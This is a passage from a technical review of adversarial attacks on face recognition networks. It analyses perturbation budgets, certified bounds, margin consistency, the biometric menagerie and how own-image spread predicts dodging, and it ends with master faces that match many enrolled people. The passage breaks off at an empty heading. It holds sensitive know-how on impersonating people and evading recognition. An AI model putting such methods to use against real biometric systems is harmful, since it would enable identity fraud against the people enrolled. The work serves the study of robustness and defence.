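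minimum l2 budget ≈ √(2(1 − τ)) / σ

Xu and colleagues' formula gives the same result if *b* is zero and κ is −σ². Since the numerator is the same for every image, such an experiment tests only whether local sensitivity predicts vulnerability.

The estimate is rougher than the one for two different photographs. At a threshold of 0.35, the embedding has to rotate by almost 70 degrees, and the Jacobian describes only the start of that rotation. The gradient is also zero at the starting point, so an attack that follows it needs a small random perturbation first.

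Part of the sensitivity comes from scaling the embedding to length one. If *z* is the network's raw output, the scaled vector is *z*/‖*z*‖, and its Jacobian contains a factor of 1/‖*z*‖. Other things being equal, the same pixel change moves the embedding further when the raw vector is shorter. Scaling already requires computing ‖*z*‖, but a system that stores only the scaled vectors discards it.

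### Guaranteed lower bounds

The estimates so far can be too high or too low. A Lipschitz constant gives a bound that holds with certainty. A network has Lipschitz constant *L* if its output never moves by more than *L* times the change in its input. Because the reference embedding has length one, the similarity cannot change by more than the embedding moves:

|*s*(*x* + δ) − *s*(*x*)| ≤ ‖*f*(*x* + δ) − *f*(*x*)‖ ≤ *L*‖δ‖

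Therefore, no perturbation smaller than |*s*(*x*) − τ| / *L* can change the decision. Khazem (2026) proves the corresponding result for classifiers in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*. That result needs *L* to hold only within some distance of the image, as long as the perturbation stays within that distance. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) gives the same inverse dependence on *L* for any *p*-norm.

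The curvature of the sphere allows a slightly better bound. To dodge, the embedding has to turn from an angle of arccos *s* to one of arccos τ, measured from the reference. The straight-line distance between those positions is

2 sin((arccos τ − arccos *s*) / 2)

For image A, this distance is 0.415 instead of 0.35, which raises the guaranteed budget by about a fifth. For an image compared with its own copy, the distance is √(2(1 − τ)), as found above. At a threshold of 0.35, that is 1.14 instead of 0.65.

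These guarantees are of little help in ranking faces by vulnerability. Dividing every margin by a single *L* for the whole network leaves the images in the order of their clean margins. Their true budgets may follow a different order, since a budget can exceed its bound by any amount. With *L* = 1, for example, an image with a margin of 0.3 could have a true budget of exactly 0.3, while one with a margin of 0.2 could have a true budget of 0.9. A constant computed separately around each image would capture differences in sensitivity, but finding it exactly is as intractable as finding the minimum budget.

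The global constant of an ordinary deep network is also typically very large, as *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations* (2025) notes, so the guaranteed radius is tiny. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) surveys ten years of networks designed to avoid this problem. Their structure keeps *L* small and known, so they can return a guaranteed radius with each decision without a separate verifier.

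*LipSim* (2023) comes closest to the face setting. It compares embeddings by cosine similarity, using a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 trained to imitate an existing measure of visual similarity. Given a picture and two alternatives, it picks the more similar one and computes how much the picture can change before that choice is no longer guaranteed to stay the same. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) obtains an l2 guarantee by smoothing the embedding with random noise, for systems that recognise a category from a handful of examples. Its conclusion lists the amount of computation required as a remaining problem. Both approaches change the network, so neither shows which faces are vulnerable in a system already in use.

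*Envisage* (2026), a system that previews the results of facial surgery, includes a rare measurement of ArcFace's sensitivity to pixel changes. Its developers added random noise of five strengths to part of the face in 51 cases. The cosine similarity to the clean image shifted by a median of 6 millionths per unit of l2 noise, with a 95th percentile of 12 millionths and a maximum of 19 millionths. They use the 95th percentile as an upper bound on the effect of an edit, but 5% of their samples exceed it. An attacker who chose the direction of the noise could exceed it by far more.

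The spread in these 255 values reflects both differences in sensitivity between faces and the strength of the noise. Each image was compared with its own noisy copy, and the similarity between the two falls with the square of a small change, so the shift per unit of noise depends on how strong the noise is.

### Margin consistency

If ordering images by clean margin gave the same order as ordering them by minimum budget, the clean margin would be a sufficient predictor. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) call this property margin consistency in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*. They define it for classifiers, using the logit margin, which is the gap between the two highest class scores. A network is margin-consistent if, for any two images, the one with the smaller logit margin is also closer to the decision boundary in pixel space.

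They prove that the margin can sort vulnerable images from safe ones at every budget exactly when this condition holds. If the two orders agree, then for any budget ε some cut-off on the margin separates the images an attacker can reach from the rest. If even one pair is in the wrong order, no cut-off classifies both images correctly at a budget between their minimum budgets.

To test how close real networks come to having this property, Ngnawé and colleagues used networks that had gone through adversarial training, where a network learns from both clean and attacked images. They estimated each image's minimum budget with FAB, an attack that searches for the nearest boundary point without a fixed limit, and compared the images' ranking by budget with their ranking by logit margin. CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet is a larger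 collection of everyday photographs.

| Dataset and norm | Networks | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, l-infinity | 17 | 0.68 to 0.82 |
| CIFAR10, l-infinity, exceptions | 2 | 0.28 and 0.43 |
| CIFAR100, l-infinity | 13 | 0.74 to 0.85 |
| CIFAR10, l2 | 10 | 0.66 to 0.80 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 5 | 0.63 to 0.78 |

A tau of 0.68 means that the margin orders 84% of pairs correctly, and 0.85 means 92%. These are strong results for a number that comes from one ordinary pass through the network. Ngnawé and colleagues also tried to identify the images that an attacker could flip with a budget of 8 levels. To catch 95% of them, they had to flag 12% to 33% of the safe images too on the CIFAR networks, and about 83% on the two exceptional networks.

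Both exceptions came from training methods that directly enlarge the distance between images and the boundary. This may partly explain their weak correlations, although a network trained by one of these methods for l2 attacks reached a correlation of 0.66. The strength of the correlation did not depend on how well a network resisted attacks overall, so poor robustness does not explain the exceptions. The weaker of the two also had very different correlations for different categories of image. A face network could likewise have a good average correlation but predict vulnerability poorly for some groups of people.

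The embeddings of the two exceptional networks still contained information that the margin missed. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 images to predict the minimum budget from the clean embedding. Using its predictions instead of the margin raised tau from 0.28 to 0.57 on one network and from 0.43 to 0.62 on the other. An embedding's position can therefore indicate how sensitive it is to pixel changes as well as how far it is from the boundary. Applying this method to faces would require attacking a large sample of them first to train the predictor.

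They suggest that margin consistency arises when the network stretches distances by about the same factor around every image, at least in the directions that lead to the boundary, so that the sensitivity in the ratio above is about equal across images. In support, they found that an image's pixel distance to its nearest successful attack correlated with the distance between the embeddings of the image and the attack, and that this embedding distance correlated with the logit margin.

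The tests left out networks with ordinary training, though almost all face networks in use have been trained that way. Ngnawé and colleagues reason that distances to the boundary may mean little on a fragile network, where an attacker can flip the decision on every image. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026), which applies the idea to slides of lung tissue, repeats this reasoning. But images can still be ranked by minimum budget, even when all the budgets are small.

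A better reason to expect a weaker correlation on an ordinary network is that ordinary training doesn't discourage sharp responses to pixel changes. Adversarial training does so indirectly, which may also make sensitivity more similar across images. Ngnawé and colleagues add that the property may disappear if training continues until all images in a category have nearly the same embedding, because the margins then hardly differ. Face networks learn to give each person's images similar embeddings, so they could lose the property too.

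None of these studies tests a face network. Verification is simpler than their setting in one respect, because a face system with one reference has a single boundary at a known angle from that reference. In their setting, the logit margin measures distance in embedding space exactly only if all the class directions are equally far apart. A test on faces would also take fairly little compute. Estimates of tau on the CIFAR networks changed little with sample size, so attacking a few hundred pairs of different photographs should give a usable first answer.

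### Are similar-looking people easier to impersonate?

For impersonation, the clean margin is τ − *s*, so an attacker who already resembles the target needs a smaller increase in similarity. Pairs of strangers usually score well below the threshold. In *A Random-patch based Defense Strategy Against Physical Attacks for Face Recognition Systems* (2023), the impersonation pairs had an average similarity of 0.0296 before the attack.

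The experiment that comes closest to comparing similar targets with arbitrary ones found no advantage in choosing similar ones. In *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, Nguyen, Arora and colleagues (2020) used a projector to cast a computed pattern of light onto the attacker's face. A camera filmed the attacker for about 30 seconds, and the attempt succeeded if the attacker's similarity to the target passed a threshold set at a false match rate of one in ten thousand. The volunteers who played the attackers had full access to the two face recognition networks.

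| Target | Attackers | Attempts per network | Success on FaceNet | Success on SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rowan Atkinson | 25 | 25 | 92% | 84% |
| One of three other celebrities | 15 | 15 | 93% | 80% |
| Each of the five most similar faces in a database | 10 | 50 | 88% | 78% |

The similar targets had the lowest success rates on both networks, but the differences are too small to mean much. If the attempts are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference on FaceNet runs from 18 points higher for Atkinson than for the similar targets to 10 points lower. The real uncertainty is larger, because ten people made all 50 attempts. Different people also took part in each test, and most attempts succeeded whoever the target was. The light pattern could alter the face so much that starting closer to the target matters little. Comparing minimum budgets would be more sensitive,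 because it would still separate easy targets from hard ones when every attack eventually works.

Studies that limit the change or use other kinds of attack do find that resemblance helps. Li and colleagues' comparison of young white men with random pairs changed both the attackers and the targets, but in a further test they kept young white men as the attackers and varied only the targets. At a noise level of 2, the attackers could pass for about 40% of targets who differed from them in age or gender, but for only 31.85% of targets with a different skin colour. *Is Face Recognition Safe from Realizable Attacks?* (2022) also reports that impersonation succeeded when attacker and victim shared attributes such as race, gender or facial hair, but it gives examples, not rates. Both studies judged resemblance by visible attributes, which only partly determine how close two embeddings are.

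*Multiple-Identity Image Attacks Against Face-based Identity Verification* (2019) measures the starting distance in an embedding space. The attacker and an accomplice create one image that is meant to match both of them. This succeeded about 66% of the time with a random accomplice and about 77% with one from the half of the population more similar to the attacker, which implies about 55% for the less similar half. The attack measured similarity with one network and targeted a different one, so the advantage carried over between networks. But it generated a new face image instead of adding a small perturbation to an existing one, so the result supports starting distance as a predictor only indirectly.

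Research on stricter thresholds has not yet filled the gap. In *Breaking High Confidence*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) attacked systems set to a false match rate of one in a million. They submitted 100 prepared face images, used the returned similarity scores to estimate the target's embedding, and reconstructed a face from it. In the black-box setting, the attack succeeded for 32.63% to 89.27% of targets on three open-source networks. Because it does not start from the attacker's own photograph, the results cannot be broken down by starting similarity.

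Their thresholds of 0.52 to 0.55 do suggest how the advantage of starting with a higher similarity to the target should change. Consider two strangers whose similarities to a target are 0 and 0.15. At a threshold of 0.284, the first has to cover 2.1 times as much distance as the second. At 0.542, the ratio is only 1.4, so differences in sensitivity are more likely to determine which of them needs the smaller budget. The effect is the opposite for dodging. Two genuine pairs with similarities of 0.6 and 0.8 have margins that differ by a factor of 1.6 at the lower threshold and 4.5 at the higher one. If sensitivity varies independently of the margin, the clean margin should therefore predict dodging better in a strict system and impersonation better in a lenient one.

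## How tightly a person's own images cluster

Own-cluster spread is measured for a person, whereas the clean margin is measured for a pair of images and local sensitivity for a single photograph. Anyone who has the embeddings of a few of a person's photographs can compute the spread without the network's parameters. If people with loosely clustered photographs are easier to attack, their stored embeddings would be enough to pick them out in advance.

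### Sheep, goats, lambs and wolves

The idea that some people are systematically harder to recognise is older than deep face networks and comes from voice recognition. Doddington, Liggett and colleagues (1998), in *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves*, divided speakers into four types by the errors they cause:

- Sheep are ordinary users, for whom the system works about as well as usual.
- Goats are hard to recognise, so the system often fails to match them with themselves.
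- Lambs are easy to imitate, so the system often accepts other people as them.
- Wolves are good at passing for other people. *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (2022) describes master faces as synthetic wolves.

Doddington and colleagues tested whether speakers differ in these ways, using telephone recordings of women made with one type of microphone. Among 39 speakers with at least five recordings each, scores against the speaker's own voice model varied between speakers by more than chance would explain. The quarter ranked most goat-like accounted for 75% of the missed matches. That share is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same recordings were used both to rank the speakers and to count their misses, and because the 535 genuine comparisons would have produced only about five misses at the 1% miss rate used for the count.

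They thought it unlikely that goats form a separate class and expected a continuum. They also warned that some of the differences might come from circumstances, such as the type of phone a speaker used. Among the 39 speakers, how goat-like someone was had no apparent correlation with how lamb-like or wolf-like they were.

Yager and Dunstone (2010) added four groups by looking at both kinds of similarity together:

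| | Low similarity to other people | High similarity to other people |
|---|---|---|
| High similarity to own images | Doves | Chameleons |
| Low similarity to own images | Phantoms | Worms |

In biometrics, the people who are easiest for a system to handle are called doves, and the hardest are called worms. *Empirical Studies of the Existence of the Biometric Menagerie* reports statistical evidence of three other types, called goats, lambs and wolves, in a standard collection of face photographs.

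These labels depend on the system as well as on the person. Houmani and Garcia-Salicetti (2016), in *On Hunting Animals of the Biometric Menagerie for Online Signature*, quote Yager and Dunstone's warning that "a person cannot be labeled an animal independent of a specific algorithm". When they matched the signatures of 100 people with two methods, one method produced far more worms and lambs than the other. *The Biometric Menagerie* (2012), on iris recognition, reports that even changing the settings of a single system shifts the boundaries between the groups.

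### A score for uniqueness

In *How Unique Is a Face*, Balazia, Happy and colleagues (2021) combined the two kinds of similarity into one number. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the distribution of scores between images of the same person differs from the distribution between images of different people. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate.

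Garofalo, Van hamme and colleagues (2022), in *One of a Kind*, used an approximation of this score in the most direct test so far of whether own-cluster spread predicts vulnerability. Let *G* be the embeddings of one person's images and *I* the embeddings of other people's images, and let *D*(*g*, *S*) be the average distance from an embedding *g* to the members of a set *S*. The person's uniqueness is

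*U* = (1/|*G*|) Σ log( *D*(*g*, *I*) / *D*(*g*, *G*) )

where the sum runs over every *g* in *G*. A score of 0 would mean that the person's images lie no closer to one another than to strangers' images. Because the logarithm is natural, a score of 0.53 means that strangers are on average *e*^0.53, or about 1.7, times as far away as the person's own images.

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference, so the score splits into two parts:

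*U* = InterU + IntraU

InterU = (1/|*G*|) Σ log *D*(*g*, *I*)

IntraU = −(1/|*G*|) Σ log *D*(*g*, *G*)

InterU increases with a person's distance from other people in embedding space, and IntraU increases as the person's own images get closer together. IntraU is therefore the spread of those images with the sign reversed.

### Does a tight cluster make dodging harder?

Garofalo and colleagues considered a person who alters a photograph before posting it so that a face verification system will not match it. They tested six networks with FGSM and BIM, each under the l2 and l-infinity norms, for 24 settings in total. The attacker had full access to the network, and the networks had no defences. The photographs came from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of 13,233 images of 5,749 people. They found minimum budgets by binary search, averaged them for each person, and used Kendall's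 tau to compare the ranking of people by minimum budget with the ranking by uniqueness.

Each range in the table covers the four attacks on one network. The third column gives the share of genuine pairs that the network accepts at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.05%.

| Network | Average *U* | Genuine pairs accepted | Tau for *U* | Tau for IntraU | Tau for InterU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceTransformer | 0.527 | 99.73% | 0.34 to 0.44 | 0.34 to 0.44 | −0.17 to 0.02 |
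| FaceTransformer, overlapping patches | 0.535 | 99.60% | 0.35 to 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.46 | −0.26 to −0.08 |
| MobileFace | 0.437 | 98.20% | 0.40 to 0.45 | 0.41 to 0.46 | −0.19 to −0.08 |
| IR50, softmax loss | 0.680 | 98.17% | 0.39 to 0.47 | 0.40 to 0.46 | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| IR50, CosFace loss | 0.512 | 99.17% | 0.41 to 0.49 | 0.39 to 0.49 | −0.17 to −0.09 |
| FaceNet | 0.730 | 85.80% | 0.37 to 0.44 | 0.39 to 0.45 | −0.20 to −0.14 |

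In all 24 settings, people with higher uniqueness (*U*) tended to need a larger perturbation. Tau ranged from 0.34 to 0.49, which means that ranking people by uniqueness puts 67% to 75% of pairs in the right order. IntraU alone predicts perturbation size just as well, with a tau within 0.02 of *U*'s in every setting. Uniqueness is therefore predictive mainly because it measures how close a person's images are to one another, and their distance from everyone else's images adds almost nothing.

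The people most vulnerable to dodging are the menagerie's goats, whose ordinary photographs a system tends to reject. Conversely, Garofalo and colleagues conclude that someone whose photographs cluster tightly is harder to protect with tools that hide faces from recognition systems. They also point out a complication for systems that set a separate threshold for each user. Such a system might relax a goat's threshold to accept more of that person's photographs, but every change of threshold also changes the budget an attack needs.

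The evidence comes from a short conference poster that does not state how many people the test included, but its significance tests allow a rough estimate. Most of the 24 correlations for InterU were not significant at the 5% level, which implies that a tau of about 0.14 was not significant. Under the usual test, a tau of that size would have been significant with around 100 people, so the sample was probably smaller. With 90 people, a tau of 0.42, the average over the 24 settings, would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.30 to 0.53. That interval is clearly above zero but too wide to tell whether the correlation is stronger on one network than on another. The 24 settings are also not independent confirmations, since they all involve the same people and photographs.

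FGSM and BIM are both fairly weak by current standards, so some of the measured budgets will be larger than the true minimum. FGSM's single step can also fail at a large budget after succeeding at a smaller one, and a binary search is only reliable if that never happens. This doesn't seem to have created the correlation. Under the l-infinity norm, tau was 0.02 to 0.11 higher with FGSM than with BIM on every network, but under the l2 norm BIM's tau was at least as high as FGSM's on every network.

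### Do networks agree on who is unique?

Garofalo and colleagues also identified the most and least unique people on each network and counted how many in each group the six networks had in common. They compared this overlap with that of six randomly drawn groups. They conclude that networks share unique identities, especially when their architectures are similar, but they report the overlap only as a plotted curve.

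Random selection is a low baseline. If each network's half were selected at random, a person in one network's half would appear in the other five with a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%. With groups of 20%, the probability falls to 0.03%. An overlap well above these values shows some agreement between the networks, but most of the people in each group could still differ between networks. All the networks also received the same photographs, so someone whose pictures included a blurred one and a profile view would probably have a loose cluster on every network, whatever that person's face is like.

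### Spread as a sign of sensitivity

The obvious explanation for the correlation is that a goat's photographs resemble one another less, so a goat starts closer to the threshold. As Garofalo and colleagues print their equations, this cannot be right. They compare the altered image with its own clean copy, which leaves only local sensitivity to make the minimum budgets differ. (One inequality in the equations appears to be reversed. It counts an attack as successful while the distance between the two embeddings is *below* the threshold, which is already true before the attack.)

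On this reading, the experiment links two different kinds of movement in embedding space. A person's photographs differ in pose, lighting and expression, and own-cluster spread reflects how far those natural changes move the embedding:

log(spread) ≈ log(size of the natural changes) + log(sensitivity to them)

The minimum budget depends on how sensitive the embedding is in the worst direction. Spread and minimum budget will correlate if faces whose embeddings respond strongly to a change of lighting also respond strongly to an adversarial pattern. This may not hold, because natural changes cover only a few of the many directions in pixel space. If spread and minimum budget were jointly normal, a tau of 0.42 would correspond to a Pearson correlation of 0.61, and spread would account for only about 37% of the variation in minimum budgets.

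The attacks may not have run as the equations describe. When the reference is the clean copy, FGSM has no gradient to follow until the image is given a small random perturbation, and the poster mentions no such step. Garofalo and colleagues also built their attacks on the code of RobFR, in which Yang and colleagues attacked pairs of images from a test set. If the reference was a different photograph of the person, goats would start closer to the threshold after all, and the correlation might largely reflect the clean margin. Repeating the experiment with both kinds of reference would show whether it does.

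The two effects would multiply in a deployed system, which always compares different photographs. Suppose one person's images have an average similarity of 0.75 and another's 0.60, with a threshold of 0.30. The clean margins are 0.45 and 0.30, a ratio of 1.5. If the second person's images are also 1.2 times as sensitive, the first person's minimum budget is about 1.8 times the second's. So if the link with sensitivity is real, own-cluster spread should predict dodging better in practice than it did in this experiment.

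### Why distance to other people predicted so little

InterU is barely affected by a face's neighbours, so its low correlations are not evidence that neighbours have no bearing on the face's vulnerability.

InterU averaged between 3.465 and 3.467 on all six networks. Two perpendicular vectors of length √512 are 32 apart, and the natural logarithm of 32 is about 3.466. Garofalo and colleagues therefore most likely scaled the 512-entry embeddings to that length. If so, InterU reflects little more than the scaling and the fact that two different people's embeddings are usually close to perpendicular.

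An average over everyone also hides the few people who are close. For embeddings of length one, the average squared distance from *g* to a set of other people is

2 − 2 *g* · *m*

where *m* is the mean of their embeddings. If those embeddings point in all directions, *m* is close to zero and the average is close to 2 wherever *g* lies. Take a person with 5,000 strangers at a distance of 1.41, and move ten of them in to a distance of 1.0. The ten now have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the person, so ArcFace at its threshold of 0.284 would accept all of them as that person. Yet the average distance falls by only 0.06%, which lowers *U* by 0.0006. In the results plotted for one network, people's scores ranged from about 0.4 to 0.7.

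Balazia and colleagues recognised this weakness in their own measure. Even an identical twin hardly changes an average over all other people, so they proposed an alternative that uses only the closest other person. Garofalo and colleagues did not test that version, so local impostor density remains untested as a predictor here. Dodging is also the wrong attack for such a test, because whether an image still matches one stored reference doesn't depend on where other people's embeddings lie.

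The negative correlations are harder to explain. On the FaceTransformer with overlapping patches, BIM gave a significant tau of −0.26 under both norms, so people slightly *further* from the average stranger needed smaller perturbations. Garofalo and colleagues leave this for future study.

Averages are similarly limited for comparing whole networks. FaceNet had the highest average uniqueness of the six but by far the worst recognition, rejecting about 14% of genuine pairs at an FMR of 0.05%. If strangers' embeddings are on average perpendicular, its uniqueness of 0.73 implies a typical similarity of about 0.77 between images of the same person, compared with 0.65 for the FaceTransformer and 0.58 for MobileFace. But errors depend on the least similar photographs of one person and the most similar photographs of two people. FaceNet evidently gives a small share of strangers very similar embeddings,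 which would explain why Parlayıcı and colleagues had to set a much higher threshold for it than for the other networks they tested. Many genuine pairs fall below such a threshold.

### Faces or photographs?

A person's cluster can be loose because the network handles their face badly or because the collection contains varied photographs of them. The best evidence on how much the photographs matter comes from *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry* (Öztürk and Marcel, 2026), which did not involve attacks. Öztürk and Marcel trained 180 face networks to find out whether the shape of a person's cluster shows that the person was in the training data. One of their measures was the average cosine similarity between a person's images, which is another way to express own-cluster spread.

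Two of their comparisons kept the people the same and changed the photographs:

- Image quality. When one image in each test pair was of poor quality, the average similarity fell by 1.64 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the typical person in the degraded set has a looser cluster than about 95% of people in the ordinary one.
- Pose. Adding profile views to frontal ones lowered the average similarity by 2.27 standard deviations, which puts the typical person below about 99% of people in the frontal set.

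Other differences mattered much less. The range of ages in a person's photographs had almost no correlation with average similarity (0.01), and ethnicity, divided into four groups, explained about 2% of the variation between people.

Image quality could therefore produce the correlation that Garofalo and colleagues found, without any lasting difference between faces. Poor photographs might both spread out a person's embeddings and make the network more sensitive to small pixel changes. This could happen if blurred faces produce shorter raw vectors, whose direction pixel changes can alter more easily. People with poor photographs would then have loose clusters and small minimum budgets. Own-cluster spread would still predict which of these images are vulnerable, but the ranking would change if the same people supplied better photographs.

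An older experiment suggests how unstable such rankings can be. Dutta, Veldhuis and Spreeuwers (2013), in *Can Facial Uniqueness be Inferred from Impostor Scores?*, examined a measure of uniqueness that uses only a face's similarity scores with other people:

*u* = (highest score − average score) / (highest score − lowest score)

One study computed uniqueness twice for each of 198 people, using photographs from different sessions and comparing them with the same 2,242 strangers. If uniqueness is a property of the face, the two values should agree. For the commercial system FaceVACS, the correlation was 0.68 when both photographs were sharp and frontal. It fell to 0.13 when the second photograph had heavy motion blur, to 0.15 with heavy noise and to 0.07 from the most extreme side view. Such changes affect modern networks much less, so the exact figures are out of date. The measure also compares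 a person with other people, instead of comparing the person's own images with each other. Still, even with good photographs in both sessions, less than half of the variation in uniqueness carried over from one to the other.

Another problem is that most people have very few photographs. Balazia and colleagues count 1,680 people in Labeled Faces in the Wild with two or more images. These people average 5.5 images each, but the standard deviation is 16.3 because a few have a great many. For someone with two images, the estimate of spread comes from a single distance, so it is imprecise. Random error of this kind normally weakens a correlation, so the true link could be stronger than a tau of 0.42 suggests.

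The formula could make this problem worse if *D*(*g*, *G*) includes the zero distance from an image to itself. For a person with *k* images, including it multiplies the average by (*k* − 1)/*k*, which adds log(*k*/(*k* − 1)) to IntraU. The added amount is 0.69 for two images, 0.22 for five and 0.05 for twenty. Differences of that size are comparable to the whole range of scores plotted. The poster does not specify whether the average excludes this zero distance, or whether everyone had a similar number of images.

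Training data can also tighten a cluster. Öztürk and Marcel compared people in a network's training data with others from the same collection who were not. On networks trained on 1,000 people, the best of their four measures picked out the training member from a random pair at least 99% of the time. On networks trained on 100,000 people, it did so 64% to 73% of the time. If a study used training images, a tight cluster could therefore reflect the network's training on that person rather than a trait of the face. Garofalo and colleagues avoided this problem, reporting that their test photographs did not overlap with the networks' training data.

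An experimenter could separate the effect of a person's face from the effect of particular photographs by splitting each person's images in two, then measuring spread on one half and minimum attack budgets on the other. A poor photograph would then affect only one of the two measurements. Some people are consistently photographed badly, so the experimenter would also need to compare people whose images are of similar quality.

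### The missing replication

No one appears to have published a replication since 2022. Garofalo's page on researchportal.be lists publications up to 2023, but no full-length version of the poster.

The closest later work, *Fairness Properties of Face Recognition and Obfuscation Systems* (Rosenberg, Tang and colleagues, 2023), concerns groups instead of individuals. It studied tools that alter photographs to prevent recognition, and found that networks cluster faces by demographic group, which makes the tools less effective for faces from minority groups. This supports the idea that the layout of the embeddings affects how easily someone can dodge recognition. But the finding is about where groups lie relative to one another, and a person in a tight demographic cluster can still have widely scattered photographs.

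No one has tested whether own-cluster spread predicts impersonation either, though Garofalo and colleagues name this as a next step. If spread matters because it reflects local sensitivity, its effect should depend on whose photograph the attacker alters. A photograph of a goat, whose images are widely spread, would move further per unit of pixel change, so it should need a smaller perturbation to pass for someone else. The spread of the target's images should make little difference, because the attacker never alters the target's stored reference. An experiment that varied spread separately for the person in the altered photograph and for the target would show whether goats are unusually good impostors, unusually easy to impersonate, or neither.

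## Dense regions of the embedding space and faces that match many people

Own-cluster spread measures how far apart the embeddings of one person's photographs are, but impersonation depends on where other people's embeddings lie. If many people's embeddings lie in a small region of the sphere, a single point there can be within the threshold of all of them, and an image with that embedding will match every one of those people. Such crowding barely changes the average distance to strangers, which Garofalo and colleagues measured, so a test of it has to count close neighbours.

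### Crowding and the false match rate

One way to measure local impostor density around a face *x* is *c*(*x*), the share of other people whose reference embeddings have a similarity of at least τ to *f*(*x*). The false match rate (FMR) is the average of *c*(*x*) over all faces, so it does not measure how much the density varies.

A database of 1,000 people with one photograph each contains 499,500 pairs. At a false match rate of one in a thousand, about 500 of those pairs match. The matches could be spread evenly, with every person matching exactly one other. Or nearly all of them could come from a group of 32 people who all match one another (496 pairs), while almost everyone else matches nobody. A random face is equally likely to pass for a random person in both databases, but in the second, each face in the group passes for 31 other people, or 3.1% of everyone enrolled.

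Cosine similarity is symmetric, so when each person has only one image, the wolves of the biometric menagerie (people who match many others) and its lambs (people whom many others match) are the same people.

A point can also match many people who do not match one another. Suppose the members of a large group have an average similarity of *a* to each other, and let *m* be the mean of their embeddings. The squared length of *m* is then about *a*. The centre of the group is the unit vector *m*/‖*m*‖, and the members' average similarity to it is ‖*m*‖, or about √*a*. With *a* = 0.1, the typical pair is well below ArcFace's threshold of 0.284, but the average similarity to the centre is 0.32, which is high enough for a typical member to match it.

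Real face embeddings are concentrated in part of the space. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, prove that the squared cosine similarity between a randomly oriented vector in *d* dimensions and its projection onto *k* dimensions averages *k*/*d*. For 100 of 512 dimensions, this gives a similarity of about 0.44. *Breaking High Confidence* reports an average similarity of 0.64 for real faces, based on embeddings of photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) projected onto the 100 directions that best captured a large training collection. About a fifth of the dimensions therefore accounted for roughly two fifths of the embeddings' squared length.

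Even so, the embeddings do not form one big cluster. Nazari and colleagues altered a photograph of Albert Einstein to match one randomly chosen person, then two at once, and so on up to ten. The altered photograph matched a smaller share of the group as the group grew.

### Coverage as an optimisation problem

Take *Q* points *z*₁, …, *z*_Q and *n* people with reference embeddings *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ. Coverage is the share of people whom at least one of the points matches:

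coverage = (number of people *i* for whom some *z*ⱼ · *y*ᵢ ≥ τ) / *n*

An attacker with *Q* attempts would want the *Q* points that together match the most people. Paik and colleagues treat this as a maximum coverage problem, in which one picks *Q* sets that together contain as many items as possible. Here, each set contains the people matched by one candidate point. Finding the best choice is NP-hard, but a greedy method does fairly well. It repeatedly picks the point that matches the most people not yet covered. For a fixed list of candidates, it always covers at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the people that the best choice from the list would cover.

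A better set may exist, because the sphere contains infinitely many points outside any list of candidates. The measured coverage is therefore a lower bound on the best possible coverage of the people used in the search. It may overestimate coverage of everyone else, because the search fits the points to the people it uses. The chance baseline is the coverage of *Q* ordinary faces, which is about *Q* times the FMR as long as that product is small.

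Points in the embedding space can also match more people than images do, because the network may not map any realistic face to the best points. Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021), in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, divided the LFW embeddings from the Dlib network into nine clusters. The cluster centres together matched about 91.6% of the 5,749 people. But when they converted the centres into images, no single image matched more than about 2%, and a face detector recognised only two of the nine as faces.

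### Master faces on older and newer networks

Shmelkin and colleagues got much higher coverage by searching among realistic face images from the start. They tested three networks, setting the match threshold to give an FMR of about one in a thousand on FaceNet and SphereFace and using the developer's recommended threshold on Dlib. Nine master faces covered 43.82% of the people in LFW on FaceNet, 44.15% on SphereFace and 63.92% on Dlib. Nine ordinary faces would cover about 0.9% at an FMR of one in a thousand.

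These searches and the match counts used the same people. In a separate test, Shmelkin and colleagues searched on 4,038 people and counted matches among the other 1,711. A single master face matched 16.6% of them on FaceNet, 17.6% on SphereFace and 21.6% on Dlib, so overfitting cannot explain the result, at least within this collection.

The master faces tended to look old. White men over 60 are only the third most common group in LFW, but Shmelkin and colleagues note that they usually vary less than younger white men, so one face can match a larger share of them. The location of the dense regions thus depends on who is in the collection as well as on the network.

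Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022) then tested published master faces on six newer networks in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, using LFW and two other collections. At an FMR of one in a thousand, a master face matched an average of 0.01% to 0.31% of people, and its similarity scores closely resembled those of ordinary strangers. Even 0.31% is not clearly above chance, because a person counted as matched if any of their images matched, and people in the other two collections had about a dozen images each. Coverage was only 0.01% to 0.07% on LFW, even though the original searches had used people from that collection.

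Master faces made for one network may therefore fail on another. But Terhörst and colleagues did not search for new master faces on the newer networks, so their results do not rule out dense regions in those networks' embedding spaces. Later in 2022, *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* extended the search to more recent networks and a more racially diverse collection of faces.

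Terhörst and colleagues also question the idea behind master faces. If many people's embeddings clustered around one point, they argue, those people might already match each other, and the network would be failing at its ordinary task. The square-root relation shows why a cluster need not cause this failure. In a group with an average similarity of 0.1, few members match each other at a threshold of 0.284, yet the group's centre matches a typical member.

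### Measurements on current networks

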